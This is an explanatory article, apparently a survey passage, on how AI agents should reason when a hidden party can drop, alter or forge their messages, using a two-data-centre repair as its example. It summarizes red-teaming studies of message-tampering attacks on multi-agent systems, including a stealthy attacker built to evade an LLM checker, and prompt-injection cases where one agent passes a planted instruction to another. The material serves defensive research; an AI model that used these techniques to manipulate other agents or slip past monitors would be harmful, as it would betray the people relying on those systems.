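# Coordination among AI agents when a hidden party can tamper with their messages

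## Agents, channels and the hidden party

AI programs increasingly divide work and coordinate by exchanging messages. An *agent* here is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives messages, decides and acts. A *channel* is whatever carries a message from one agent to another, including any gateway or broker on the way. The agents rarely control the channel, so someone else may be able to interfere with it. Researchers study what agents should believe and do when a hidden party, the *tamperer*, can drop, delay, alter, replay or forge their messages. They also study whether the possibility of interference alone can disrupt the agents' cooperation.

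*Tampering* here means deliberately interfering with a message after its sender has produced it. The definition excludes random noise and the sender's own lies, although either can leave the receiver with the same incorrect message.

### A repair that takes two

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its customer database in each of two data centres, which serve different regions. Agent A manages one copy and agent B manages the other. Both copies have developed the same fault. The repair compares them record by record, so both agents must launch it at two in the morning. If only one launches, its copy goes offline for the night and the fault remains. If neither does, both copies run slowly until the engineers arrive. The agents can communicate only through a relay, a message server run by an outside firm. An intruder may have compromised the relay, and neither agent can inspect it. At two o'clock,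 each agent must decide whether to launch based on whatever messages it has received.

The payoffs below come from a hunting example in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), with the repair in place of the hunt. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B launches | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A holds** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The 8 comes from the pool of spare machines that the two centres share. An agent that holds while the other database is offline has the whole pool to itself.

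Game theorists call this a *Stag Hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Launching corresponds to hunting the stag, and holding to hunting the hare. The Stag Hunt is a *coordination game*, meaning that each player does best by matching what the others do. If B launches, A gets 9 by launching and 8 by holding. If B holds, A gets 0 by launching and 7 by holding. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning pairs of definite choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. In one, both players launch, and in the other, both hold.

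Both agents prefer the equilibrium in which they both launch, which makes it *payoff-dominant*, but holding is safer. If A believes B will launch with probability p, A expects 9p from launching and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, from holding. Launching is better only when p exceeds 7/8. If A has no idea what B will do and sets p at one half, it expects 4.5 from launching and 7.5 from holding. The equilibrium in which both hold is therefore *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric two-player game like this one means that holding does better against an opponent equally likely to launch or hold.

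The probability at which Stag becomes worth choosing depends on the payoffs as much as on the rules of the game. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) assigns 4 to a successful stag hunt, 0 to a failed one and 2 to Hare in either case. With two players, Stag is then worth choosing once p passes one half. The game also extends to larger groups, where the hunt succeeds if at least M of the N players choose Stag. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses four players and requires all four to choose Stag, with payoffs of 10 for a successful hunt, 0 for a failed one and 3 for Hare. A player there should choose Stag if it thinks the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%.

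### What a message can and cannot do

A message such as "I will launch" does not change the payoff table or commit A to launching. Economists call this *cheap talk*, which Farrell and Rabin describe as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may affect the listener's beliefs. It matters only because B may respond to it, for instance by raising its estimate of p above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a message. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what it said. "I will launch" passes this test, because if A thinks B believes it, A expects B to launch and then gets 9 by launching but 8 by holding still. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will launch" fails this test, because an A that plans to hold still also gains from B's launching (8 instead of 7). The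 game theorist Robert Aumann concluded in 1990 that such a message should not be believed. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal. The motive to lie comes from the one-point difference between 8 and 7. It disappears under Liu and colleagues' payoffs, because a player that chooses Hare gets 2 whatever the others do.

Even an honest message over a sound channel does not by itself create common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes *mutual knowledge*, where everyone knows a fact, from *common knowledge*, where everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If each student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late, the class has mutual knowledge, but each student may still think that nobody else has heard. Once a student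 says it aloud in front of the others, it becomes common knowledge.

The agents in the data centres have no such room to speak in. Suppose A's message "I will launch" reaches B intact. B now knows A's plan, but A does not know that B knows it. A should launch only if it is confident that B will, and B's willingness depends on how confident B thinks A is. If B sends a confirmation and it arrives, A's doubt is settled, but B does not know whether it arrived. This regress is the core of the electronic mail game, a puzzle about two generals and an unreliable messenger. *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (Koessler, 2000) traces the puzzle to 1978.

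### One wrong message, three causes

Suppose that B receives the words "I will launch", but A is going to hold. B launches alone and gets 0. At least three different histories could have led to this outcome, and B would have received the same words in a fourth, where nothing went wrong.

| History | A's plan | What A sent | What B received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest message | Launch | "I will launch" | "I will launch" |
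| Random noise | Hold | "I will not launch" | "I will launch" |
| Lying sender | Hold | "I will launch" | "I will launch" |
| Tampering | Hold | "I will not launch" | "I will launch" |

In the noise row, a software fault dropped the word "not", and in the tampering row, an intruder in the relay deleted it. B sees only the three words in the last column. If B has no other information, any rule it follows takes those words as input and so must produce the same response in all four rows. B may well think one history more likely than another, but only because of what it already believed about A, the relay and the rate of faults.

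Adding a third party does not necessarily reveal who is at fault. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, consider three processors, A, B and C, that can only exchange messages in pairs. C tells A that its value is 1 and tells B that its value is 2. When B reports to A that C said 2, A cannot tell whether C gave out two different values or B altered the one it passed on. If links can also fail, a faulty link is another possible cause. For algorithms that use unsigned messages, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, note that the failure of a line between two processors looks the same as the failure of one of the processors. Silence can be ambiguous too. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) explains that when delivery times have no limit, nobody can distinguish a player that sent nothing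 from one whose message is still on its way.

Some models of corrupted messages set aside the question of cause. *Tolerating Corrupted Communication* (Biely, Charron-Bost and colleagues, 2007) lists three places where a message can go wrong: the sender may send the wrong thing, the receiver may take it in wrongly, or the channel may change it. The paper then limits how many altered messages each process may receive in a round, without looking for a "culprit". The survey *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (2016) describes related models in which every participant is sound and different sets of links fail at different times. This is a sensible way to design a group that must reach a decision soon, but it doesn't help B decide whom to believe afterwards.

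How B should adjust its trust in A depends on what caused the bad message. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes models of trust that separate beliefs about a partner's competence from beliefs about its willingness to cooperate. A message garbled by A's own software counts against A's competence, and a lie counts against its willingness. Tampering in the relay counts against neither, and is for whoever runs the relay to fix. If B mistakes tampering for a lie, it will discount A's honest messages on later nights, and the tamperer will have damaged those repairs too without altering another message. Mistaking a lie for tampering also does harm. If A lied, it can blame the relay, and B can't disprove that from the text of the message.

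The causes also call for different kinds of reasoning. Noise is not aimed at the most damaging moment, and Lamport and colleagues observe that a simple randomizing code is enough to expose it, whereas exposing tampering by a "malicious intelligence" is a problem in cryptography. A lying sender falls between the two. Game theorists usually assume that a player deviates only when it benefits from doing so, so B can use the payoff table to work out when A would gain from lying. The table does not include the tamperer's payoffs. Unless B has some independent idea of what the tamperer wants, B has to allow for whatever tampering would cause the most damage.

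Experiments with language models have covered both lying and alteration. In El Mir and colleagues' study, the adversarial agent lies by announcing "stag" and then hunting hare. Liu and colleagues let an agent choose honestly, then have the simulator reverse its choice. If agent A picks Stag, agent B reads Hare, with no sign that anything has changed. Liu and colleagues call A "corrupted" rather than "adversarial" because the model itself intended no harm. Their intervention goes beyond tampering with a message because the simulator also carries out the reversed action, so A's action matches the false report.

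### Mistrust, deception and breakdown

Interference, or the fear of it, can hurt a group in three ways that are easy to run together.

*Mistrust* means that agents stop believing one another. For example, A truthfully sends "I will launch" and the message arrives intact, but B gives it little or no weight. Some doubt is prudent if the relay really is suspect, so a fair test has to compare B's doubt with the actual risk. Complete mistrust can sustain itself. Farrell and Rabin point out that cheap-talk games always have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the speaker, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

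*Deception* means that agents start to lie. The possibility of a relay attack might encourage this in at least two ways. A may expect the relay to be blamed for a false "I will launch", or A may overstate its case because it expects B to discount what it says. To show deception, an observer needs to know both what A intended and what A sent, because a lie and an alteration look identical in the messages B received.

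*Breakdown* concerns what the group does. The group may fail to act, as when both agents hold although the repair was available, or its agents may act inconsistently, as when one launches and the other holds. Computer scientists make finer distinctions. Biely and colleagues set three requirements for a group that has to settle on one value: every process eventually decides (termination), no two processes decide differently (agreement), and if all start with the same value, they can decide only on that value (integrity). Termination is a form of *liveness*, the requirement that the group reaches a decision at all, while integrity is a form of *validity*, the requirement that the decision is an allowed one. In the repair example, an agent that is still undecided at the deadline holds, so a liveness failure would show up as a missed repair rather than endless waiting.

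None of the three implies the others. If the relay changes A's "I will launch" to "I will not launch" and B believes it, A launches alone and the repair fails, even though both agents were honest and B was entirely trusting. B might also ignore every message and still launch, because the two agents have always launched at two o'clock. Recording only whether the repair succeeded would hide B's mistrust in the second case and might wrongly suggest mistrust in the first.

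### Where the question comes from

The oldest of these strands comes from distributed computing. According to Lamport's note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people working on SIFT, a project to build a fault-tolerant aircraft computer, had formulated the problem before he joined them at the research institute SRI. Pease and colleagues published the paper in 1980. It assumes that processors can fail, but that the communication medium is safe and a receiver can always identify the sender. Its digital signatures had to withstand only random failures, not an intelligent adversary. Later work, including that of Biely and colleagues, considered faults in the communication links.

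Game theorists approached the question through incentives. The philosopher David Lewis analysed common knowledge in 1969, and Aumann brought it into economics in 1976. The theory of cheap talk developed in the 1980s. For example, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studied whether firms could use it to decide which of them should enter a market with room for only one. Players in these models may have reasons to lie, but nobody alters their messages in transit.

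Experiments on attacks against groups of language-model agents date from about 2024. Unlike the agents in the older models, these agents send one another reasons as well as values. When Liu and colleagues' simulator reverses an agent's choice, it also prompts the same model to write a one-sentence justification for the new choice, so the next agent receives the altered report with a plausible argument for it.

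## Writing down what the hidden party can do

B cannot tell from the words "I will launch" what happened to them on the way, so the group's designer must decide beforehand which kinds of interference the group should withstand. A *threat model* records that decision by listing what the tamperer can and cannot see, do and know. The limits matter because no rule for handling messages can help B against a tamperer that controls everything B reads.

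### Six powers over a message

The table below covers each power separately, using a simple rule for the repair. If A plans to launch, it sends "I will launch" and launches at two o'clock, and B launches only if it has received those words.

| Power | What the intruder in the relay could do | What the agents can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Learn which night the repair is due | That their plans are private |
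| Drop | Discard "I will launch", so that A launches alone | That silence means nobody sent anything |
| Delay | Deliver "I will launch" at five past two | That a message arrives in time, or in the right order |
| Alter | Turn "I will not launch" into "I will launch" | That the words are the sender's |
| Replay | Deliver last week's "I will launch" again tonight | That a genuine message is a current one |
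| Forge | Deliver "I will launch" when A sent nothing | That a message has a sender at all |

Which agent is at risk depends on whether the intruder can forge messages or only drop them. If it can only drop them, B can believe any "I will launch" that arrives, because A must have sent it. A is then the one at risk, because it may launch alone and get 0 while B gets 8. If the intruder can forge messages, B may be the one that launches alone.

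Dropping messages can also mislead B if A is allowed to change its plan. Suppose that at one o'clock A sends "I will launch", then cancels at half past. If an intruder drops the cancellation or delays it until after two, B acts on a genuine but outdated message. The agents can prevent this by agreeing that a plan, once sent, is final.

The powers overlap, so whoever writes a threat model can grant more than they intended. A tamperer that can drop A's message and forge another in its place can in effect alter messages, even if the threat model rules out altering. Reading messages does not directly damage the repair, but it lets the tamperer leave routine traffic alone and act only on the night that matters.

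### Where the tamperer sits and what it knows

The next choice is how many links to assume the tamperer controls. Suppose the company adds two more relays and A sends a copy of its message through each. If the tamperer controls one relay, B can accept the version that appears in at least two copies. If it controls two, it can make B accept a false message by altering both copies in the same way. The threat model therefore needs to include the number of relays that may be compromised, because "some" is too vague to design against.

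The description also has to state whether the tamperer stays at one relay or moves between them. If the same relay delivers the mismatched copy every night, the engineers can replace it. A tamperer that moves to a different relay each night could make all three look unreliable within three nights, and a rule of dropping any relay that has ever disagreed would then leave the agents with none. Comparing each night's three copies without regard to past disagreements still works, as long as only one relay is bad at a time. Biely and colleagues limit altered messages round by round, which suits a tamperer that moves.

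The description should also cover what the tamperer knows. If B ignores any message that lacks the repair's ticket number, a tamperer that knows this rule can copy the number from an earlier message into its own. Rules like this tend to leak through documentation and shared software, so it is safer to assume that the tamperer knows all of them and lacks only specific secrets, such as cryptographic keys, which the agents can replace if the secrets leak.

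The last choice is whether to assume that the agents themselves, the *endpoints* of the channel, are reliable. Pease and colleagues assumed that some processors were faulty but the channel was safe. Studies of tampering usually assume reliable agents and an unsafe channel, though a real group may face both problems at once.

For the repair, a threat model might read as follows:

> An intruder may control the relay on any night. It can read, drop, delay, alter, replay or forge messages in either direction. It knows the launch rule and the payoffs. It cannot reach the agents' machines or any keys stored there, and it cannot interfere with the telephone line between the two centres' engineers.

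This short description implies that, if the agents share no secret, the intruder could have written anything B receives through the relay. B's confidence in a message then depends on how likely B thinks it is that the intruder is there. The description's last sentence also identifies a channel the engineers can use when the relay is in doubt.

### Tampering with one agent's messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, February 2025) describes what appears to be the first systematic test of such tampering on groups of language-model agents. In the attack, called *Agent-in-the-Middle*, the attacker can intercept and manipulate only the messages going to one victim agent. It cannot touch the other agents, the links between them, or any tools and databases. It knows the group's task but not how the agents are connected or which models they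 use.

The attacker was a language-model agent that read the intercepted messages and adapted its interference during the conversation. By default, the attacker and the agents under attack all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers built the groups in two software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and arranged them in four layouts. In a *chain* of three, each agent passed its work to the next. In a *tree*, pairs of agents discussed the problem and reported to a parent agent, and the two parents then settled the answer. In the *complete* layout, three agents all talked to one another. In the *random* layout, the researchers chose the connections among four agents at random for each problem.

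The attacker tried either to make the group refuse to help or to make it produce a specific output. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, that output was the answer moved four letters along, for example from A to E. On two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, it was code with an unwanted function that scans the names of files and folders. He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the group's final output contained the refusal, the shifted letter or the extra function. The table gives the attacks' success rates in AutoGen, in per cent.

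| Task and aim | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, changed answer | 93.1 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Physics questions, changed answer | 87.6 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval, added function | 95.2 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 82.6 |
| MBPP, added function | 96.9 | 90.5 | 92.4 | 76.8 |
| Biology questions, refusal | 96.3 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 89.2 |

Across both frameworks, attacks with a specific aim succeeded between 40.7% and 98.5% of the time. On the programming problems, the rate was at least 73.1%. Attacks meant to cause a refusal succeeded between 63.8% and 99.3% of the time, perhaps because stopping work is simpler than producing a particular result. This matters for the repair because a tamperer that only wants to prevent it needs to make just one agent hold.

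He and colleagues suggest that the extra function passed easily because it didn't interfere with the code that solved the problem. Another agent checking whether the program does its job can truthfully say yes. But a changed answer conflicts with what the other agents have worked out for themselves, which gives them a reason to object. The same would hold in the data centres. If the relay changed the launch time in A's message, B might notice a clash with the schedule, whereas B would have nothing to compare with an added request to send its logs to a new address. Checking a message against one's own work is therefore a weak defence against additions. Comparing it with the sender's original would expose either change.

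The gap between the two kinds of task is probably larger here than elsewhere. The multiple-choice questions have only options A to D, so moving the answer four letters along always produced a letter that wasn't an option. Changing B to C might well have drawn fewer objections.

Layout mattered most for the changed answers. In the chain, the attacker targeted the second of three agents. Only the first agent received the question, and the third, which gave the final answer, heard only from the second. In the complete layout, the other agents could object only if they spoke after the target. When He and colleagues targeted the last speaker instead of the second, attack success on the biology questions in AutoGen rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. In the tree, switching the target from a junior agent to its parent raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. A threat model that gives the tamperer one link should therefore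 assume it is the most damaging one.

The attacker's persuasiveness also mattered. The headline figures come from the most forceful of three versions of the attack. The mildest version had a success rate of 19.5% on the biology questions in AutoGen's tree, less than half that of the most forceful version.

The researchers also attacked two existing systems for writing software, again trying to add the unwanted function. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of cases whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never worked through the agents playing chief executive and chief product officer, but it worked in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. The researchers attribute the failures to the fixed goal and expected output of each ChatDev phase, which leave less room for a message to change the work. The chief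 technology officer and the programmer take part directly in the coding phase, where the other agents expect new code.

### Tampering over many rounds

A forceful attacker is easier to notice. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) studies a more patient one. Its system, MAST, aims to divert the group's output, avoid detection, and work across different tasks and layouts. The attacker controls some of the links but cannot alter the agents themselves. It watches the group over many rounds and makes small changes that add up, though in any round it may do nothing.

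To measure stealth, the researchers had a language model check whether each message fitted its sender and the task, and whether it contained anything malicious or out of place. Both this checker and the agents ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Over six sets of tasks and three layouts, MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases, with stealth scores between 67.5 and 82.6 (higher means less detection). Yan and colleagues also ran the Agent-in-the-Middle attack in the same groups. The version with a specific aim succeeded in 47.6% to 81.8% of cases, with stealth scores between 29.6 and 48.5.

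The difference in stealth is more convincing than the difference in success. The comparison of success favored MAST, which chose its own goal to suit each task, while the older attack had a fixed one. Yan and colleagues also averaged the older attack's results over all three levels of persuasiveness instead of using its strongest. The stealth scores, though, depend on the checker, and a better one might catch more. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so neither study's percentages are a forecast for the agents of late 2026. In the study by He and colleagues, stronger models in the group resisted better, but a stronger model also made a more effective attacker.

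The intruder's option to do nothing may be the most important part of MAST for the threat model. If it can wait, a month of successful repairs is weak evidence that the relay has no intruder. A check that looks at one message at a time may also miss a plan spread over ten messages.

### What transport encryption leaves open

Some multi-agent systems have no network traffic to encrypt. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run their agents inside ordinary program code, where messages pass as function calls. When agents run on different machines, their messages cross a network, and the usual protection is *transport encryption*, which scrambles the data on a connection so that outsiders can't read it or change it unnoticed.

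However, it protects only one connection at a time. In the repair, A has an encrypted connection to the relay, and the relay has another to B. The relay decrypts A's message and encrypts it again for B. It may need the plain text to decide where to send the message, scan it for malicious content or keep a log. An intruder inside the relay gets the same access and can change what B receives, even though both connections are secure.

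Intermediaries of this kind are a normal part of agent systems. Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the July 2026 version most changes deployments that use several servers and load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the same revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to the endpoints and their developers, and that network monitoring tools will miss some of the resulting attacks.

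*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) makes the broader claim that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. Whether that holds in general depends on how one draws the layers, but it fits the relay, because the encryption on B's connection passes its checks whether or not the relay changed the text first.

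End-to-end protection between A and B would do more. If A encrypts and authenticates its message with keys that only the two agents hold, B can detect a change or a forgery, and the relay can no longer read or scan the message. The relay can still drop or delay the message, and it can replay an old one unless each message carries a date or serial number. If A uses a digital signature without encryption, B can still detect tampering and the relay can still scan the message.

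*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers and finds that research on attacks outpaced work on defences by 3.9 to 1. It lists message injection and impersonation among the dangers of having several agents.

### When the message arrives as sent

Protecting the messages from A to B, even perfectly, is not enough if A itself is compromised. In October 2026, a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), described a malicious instruction that enters one agent and passes to others as an ordinary command. The receiver may check it less strictly because it comes from a trusted internal component. The report linked this danger to a flaw in Google's software, but the published details of that flaw describe a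 narrower problem.

In *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each repaired the same type of fault. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five cases, and much of the detail comes from him. The fault was in MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools and data. The servers accepted a web address from an agent and contacted it without checking where it led, so anyone who steered the agent could make the server contact a company's internal systems.

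NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, covers Google's case. It describes a component that followed redirects without restriction and did not check the final address. Google rated the flaw's severity as high (8.0). The entry concerns a server that trusted an address and does not mention one agent obeying another.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, describes the agent-to-agent version and calls it *protocol pivoting*. An attacker plants an instruction in material that one agent reads. That agent uses a tool on an internal service, then delegates a task to a second agent. The second agent inherits the trust placed in the first and deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft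 presents this as a pattern that needs further analysis and reports no actual incident. In August, *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026) had reported a closer real case, in which one AI bot deceived another and nearly compromised a Google code repository.

Neither the pattern nor the August case requires anyone to tamper with a message in transit. Suppose someone plants a line in a maintenance document that leads A to ask B to take its database offline. A sends the request, and the relay delivers it faithfully. Copies sent through other relays would match, and a digital signature would correctly confirm that the request came from A. B needs to check whether A is entitled to make this request. Antipov therefore advises developers to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and to require separate authorisation for sensitive actions.

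Tampering with the messages an agent receives can cause this problem in the messages it sends. In the Agent-in-the-Middle experiments, the attacker manipulated only what the victim received. The victim's own messages to the other agents reached them unaltered, so securing those links would not have helped.

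## Working out how far to believe a message

Under any threat model, B has to decide how far to believe the message it receives. It can use Bayes' rule to do this if it can estimate the prior probability that A would launch and the probability that the tamperer would interfere.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that A always reports its plan truthfully, as either "go" or "hold", and that B always receives one of those two words. A launches on one night in five, so B starts with a *prior*, or initial belief, of 0.2 that A will launch. Let t = 0.1 be the probability that the tamperer interferes on a given night, regardless of A's plan.

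### Two tamperers with the same rate

Suppose the tamperer flips the message whenever it interferes, turning "go" into "hold" and "hold" into "go". Over 1,000 nights, A plans to launch on 200, and "go" reaches B intact on 180 of them. A plans to hold on the other 800, and the tamperer turns 80 of those messages into "go". B therefore receives "go" on 260 nights, and A launches on 180 of them, so B should believe a "go" with probability 0.69. For any prior π, the formula is:

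> belief after "go" = π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)t]

Now suppose that the tamperer always writes "go" when it interferes. All 200 genuine "go" messages get through, along with the 80 false ones, so B's belief after "go" is 200/280, or 0.71. That is almost the same as before, but B can now rely completely on "hold", because this tamperer never writes it. With the flipping tamperer, 20 of the 740 "hold" messages are false.

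The table shows B's belief that A will launch, for three values of t.

| t | Flips: after "go" | Flips: after "hold" | Writes "go": after "go" | Writes "go": after "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0 |

The form of tampering therefore matters as well as its rate. A channel that flips half its messages is useless, and B is left with its prior. A channel that flips nine in ten is as informative as one that flips one in ten, because B can read it backwards. If the tamperer always writes "go", a higher rate steadily weakens "go" as evidence but leaves "hold" fully reliable. The reverse is true if it always writes "hold". An intruder that only wants to prevent the repair might well do the latter, so B's view of what the intruder wants should affect how it reads each message.

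Believing the opposite of each message is risky, however, because it works only while the tamperer keeps flipping them. A tamperer that learns B's rule can stop, and B would then reverse every genuine message.

B can use the same counts to work out how much to suspect the relay. Before any message arrives, the chance of tampering is 10%. After a "go" over the flipping channel, it rises to 80/260, or 31%, and after a "hold" it falls to 3%. A surprising message should therefore make B more suspicious of the relay, even when its wording looks normal.

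### What extra copies add

Odds are easier to work with when there are several messages. B's prior odds that A will launch are 1 to 4. Over the flipping channel, "go" is nine times as likely to arrive if A plans to launch (0.9) as if A plans to hold (0.1). Each "go" therefore multiplies the odds by nine. A single "go" makes them 9 to 4, which is the probability of 0.69 found above.

Suppose A sends a copy over each of three channels, and each channel flips messages independently of the others. Three matching "go" messages raise the odds to 729 to 4, a belief of about 0.99. They also make B more confident in each channel, because a false "go" would require all three to have flipped the message. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) applies the same reasoning to witnesses who may lie, and finds that each witness becomes more credible when they agree.

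If one tamperer controls all three channels and flips either every copy or none, the second and third copies always match the first. They give B no new information, so B's belief stays at 0.69.

B may not know which of these situations it is in. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one hidden intruder controls all the channels and writes "go" on every copy, and that otherwise the channels are independent. The table gives B's belief when every copy reads "go".

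| Matching copies | Channels certainly independent | 1% chance of one hidden intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.90 |
| 20 | Almost 1 | 0.77 |

If a hidden intruder may be present, B's belief that A plans to launch peaks at three copies of "go" and then falls. Independent channels that each flip one message in ten should sometimes disagree. Even if A plans to launch, twenty of them would all deliver "go" only 12% of the time, whereas the intruder would produce that result every time. As more matching copies arrive, their agreement becomes stronger evidence of the intruder, and B's belief returns towards its prior of 0.2.

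Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in *Too good to be true*, using several settings, including police identity parades. They start from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and assume that a badly run parade biases every witness. If 1% of parades are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect provide less evidence of guilt than three. For the data centres, a small chance of a shared weakness can therefore matter more than the number of copies. Relays that run the same software or have the same operator are obvious candidates for such a weakness.

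### When B has no number for the tamperer

Engineers can measure how often a relay garbles messages by accident, but they can rarely measure how often someone tampers with them deliberately. A Bayesian receiver can still assign a probability to each of several possible tampering rates and average over them. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) takes this approach to witnesses whose error rate is unknown.

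Suppose B thinks that flipping rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely. After a single "go", its belief that A will launch is 0.55, the same as if it knew the rate to be their average, 0.17. If B instead receives three copies of "go" over channels that share the same unknown rate, its belief should be 0.88, but treating the rate as a known 0.17 would give 0.97. Using the average ignores the possibility that the true rate is 0.4, which would make all three channels unreliable at once.

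B can average over forms of tampering in the same way. Suppose B thinks there is a 90% chance that nobody interferes tonight, and splits the remaining 10% equally among a tamperer that flips the message, one that writes "go" and one that writes "hold". A single "go" then gives B a belief of 0.78.

A more cautious receiver could use a worst-case rule. It lists the tamperers it considers plausible, finds each action's lowest expected payoff against any of them, and picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. This can lead to a different decision from the Bayesian approach. After three copies of "go" with the rates above, the average belief is 0.88, just over the 7/8 threshold for launching, so the Bayesian receiver launches. But if the true rate is 0.4, the belief should be only 0.46. Launching would then have an expected payoff of 4.1 and holding 7.5, so the worst-case receiver holds.

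The Bayesian answer depends on weights that B may have no evidence for, and an intruder that knows them can choose the attack B thought least likely. The worst-case answer needs no weights, but it depends heavily on which tamperers B lists as possible. If the list includes one that flips half of all messages on every channel, B will never launch, however many copies it receives, and the intruder can prevent every repair without touching a message. A worst-case rule is therefore useful only if the threat model limits what the tamperer can do.

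Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, describe a common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty: researchers group every choice without a probability into an "adversary", fix that adversary, and only then calculate probabilities. Without this step, some probabilities can't be calculated. For example, if nobody has specified how likely A is to plan a launch, B can't work out that likelihood from a message or from silence. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) likewise has the adversary or the environment set the probabilities, not the agents. A statement in its logic that an outcome has at most a given probability is therefore about the system, and no agent needs to hold that estimate.

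### What a correct agent cannot know

Another line of research, much of it from TU Wien in Vienna, mostly doesn't use probabilities. Here, an agent *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that would have left the agent with the same records. The systems are *Byzantine*, which means that faulty agents may do anything, including sending false or conflicting messages. The designer assumes that at most f agents are faulty. A faulty agent may also have false records of what it has seen and done.

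Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues (2019) state in *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* that if even one agent could have a Byzantine fault, no agent can know that it is working correctly or that any event in its records really took place.

The proof uses a thought experiment from philosophy, the *brain in a vat*, whose experiences are all artificial. Suppose that on a night when everything works, B's log records that "go" arrived from A at one o'clock and that B launched at two. If B had instead been faulty from the start, its log could contain the same entries, all fake, even though B never launched and the other agents did nothing. B can't tell from its log which case it is in, so even when everything works, it doesn't know that A sent anything.

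No agent failed on the good night, but the mere possibility of faulty agents limits what the correct ones can know, as van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems*. An agent can sometimes know that it is faulty itself. If B's log shows an action that its program never permits, then either B took a forbidden action or its log is wrong, and B is faulty in both cases.

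*The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) proves that accurate clocks do not help B, even when all agents act in step and every message arrives in the round in which it was sent. If every agent acts on schedule, B could look for messages that should have arrived and didn't, but its memory of the clock is part of its records and may be as false as the rest.

The reliable network complicated the proof because any real messages from the faulty agent would reach the others, which were supposed to remain undisturbed. Schlögl and colleagues solved this by making the agent's faulty actions imaginary as well. Clocks still have some use, because an agent that assumes it is correct can work out how many rounds have passed.

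How much of this applies to the repair depends on the threat model, which states that the intruder cannot reach the agents' machines. That rules out a brain in a vat at either data centre, but B has to trust the engineers that the machines are out of reach, since nothing in its own log could prove it. A narrower version of the problem remains at the relay, because B's log looks the same whether A sent "go" or the relay forged it.

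### Belief and hope

These results make it hard to write instructions for B. According to computer scientist Yoram Moses's *Knowledge of Preconditions Principle*, an agent that must act only when some condition holds has to know that it holds. If B may launch only when A has really sent "go", and B can never know this, B can never launch. Kuznets (2024) therefore concludes in *Communication Modalities* that knowledge is too strong a requirement for action in Byzantine systems.

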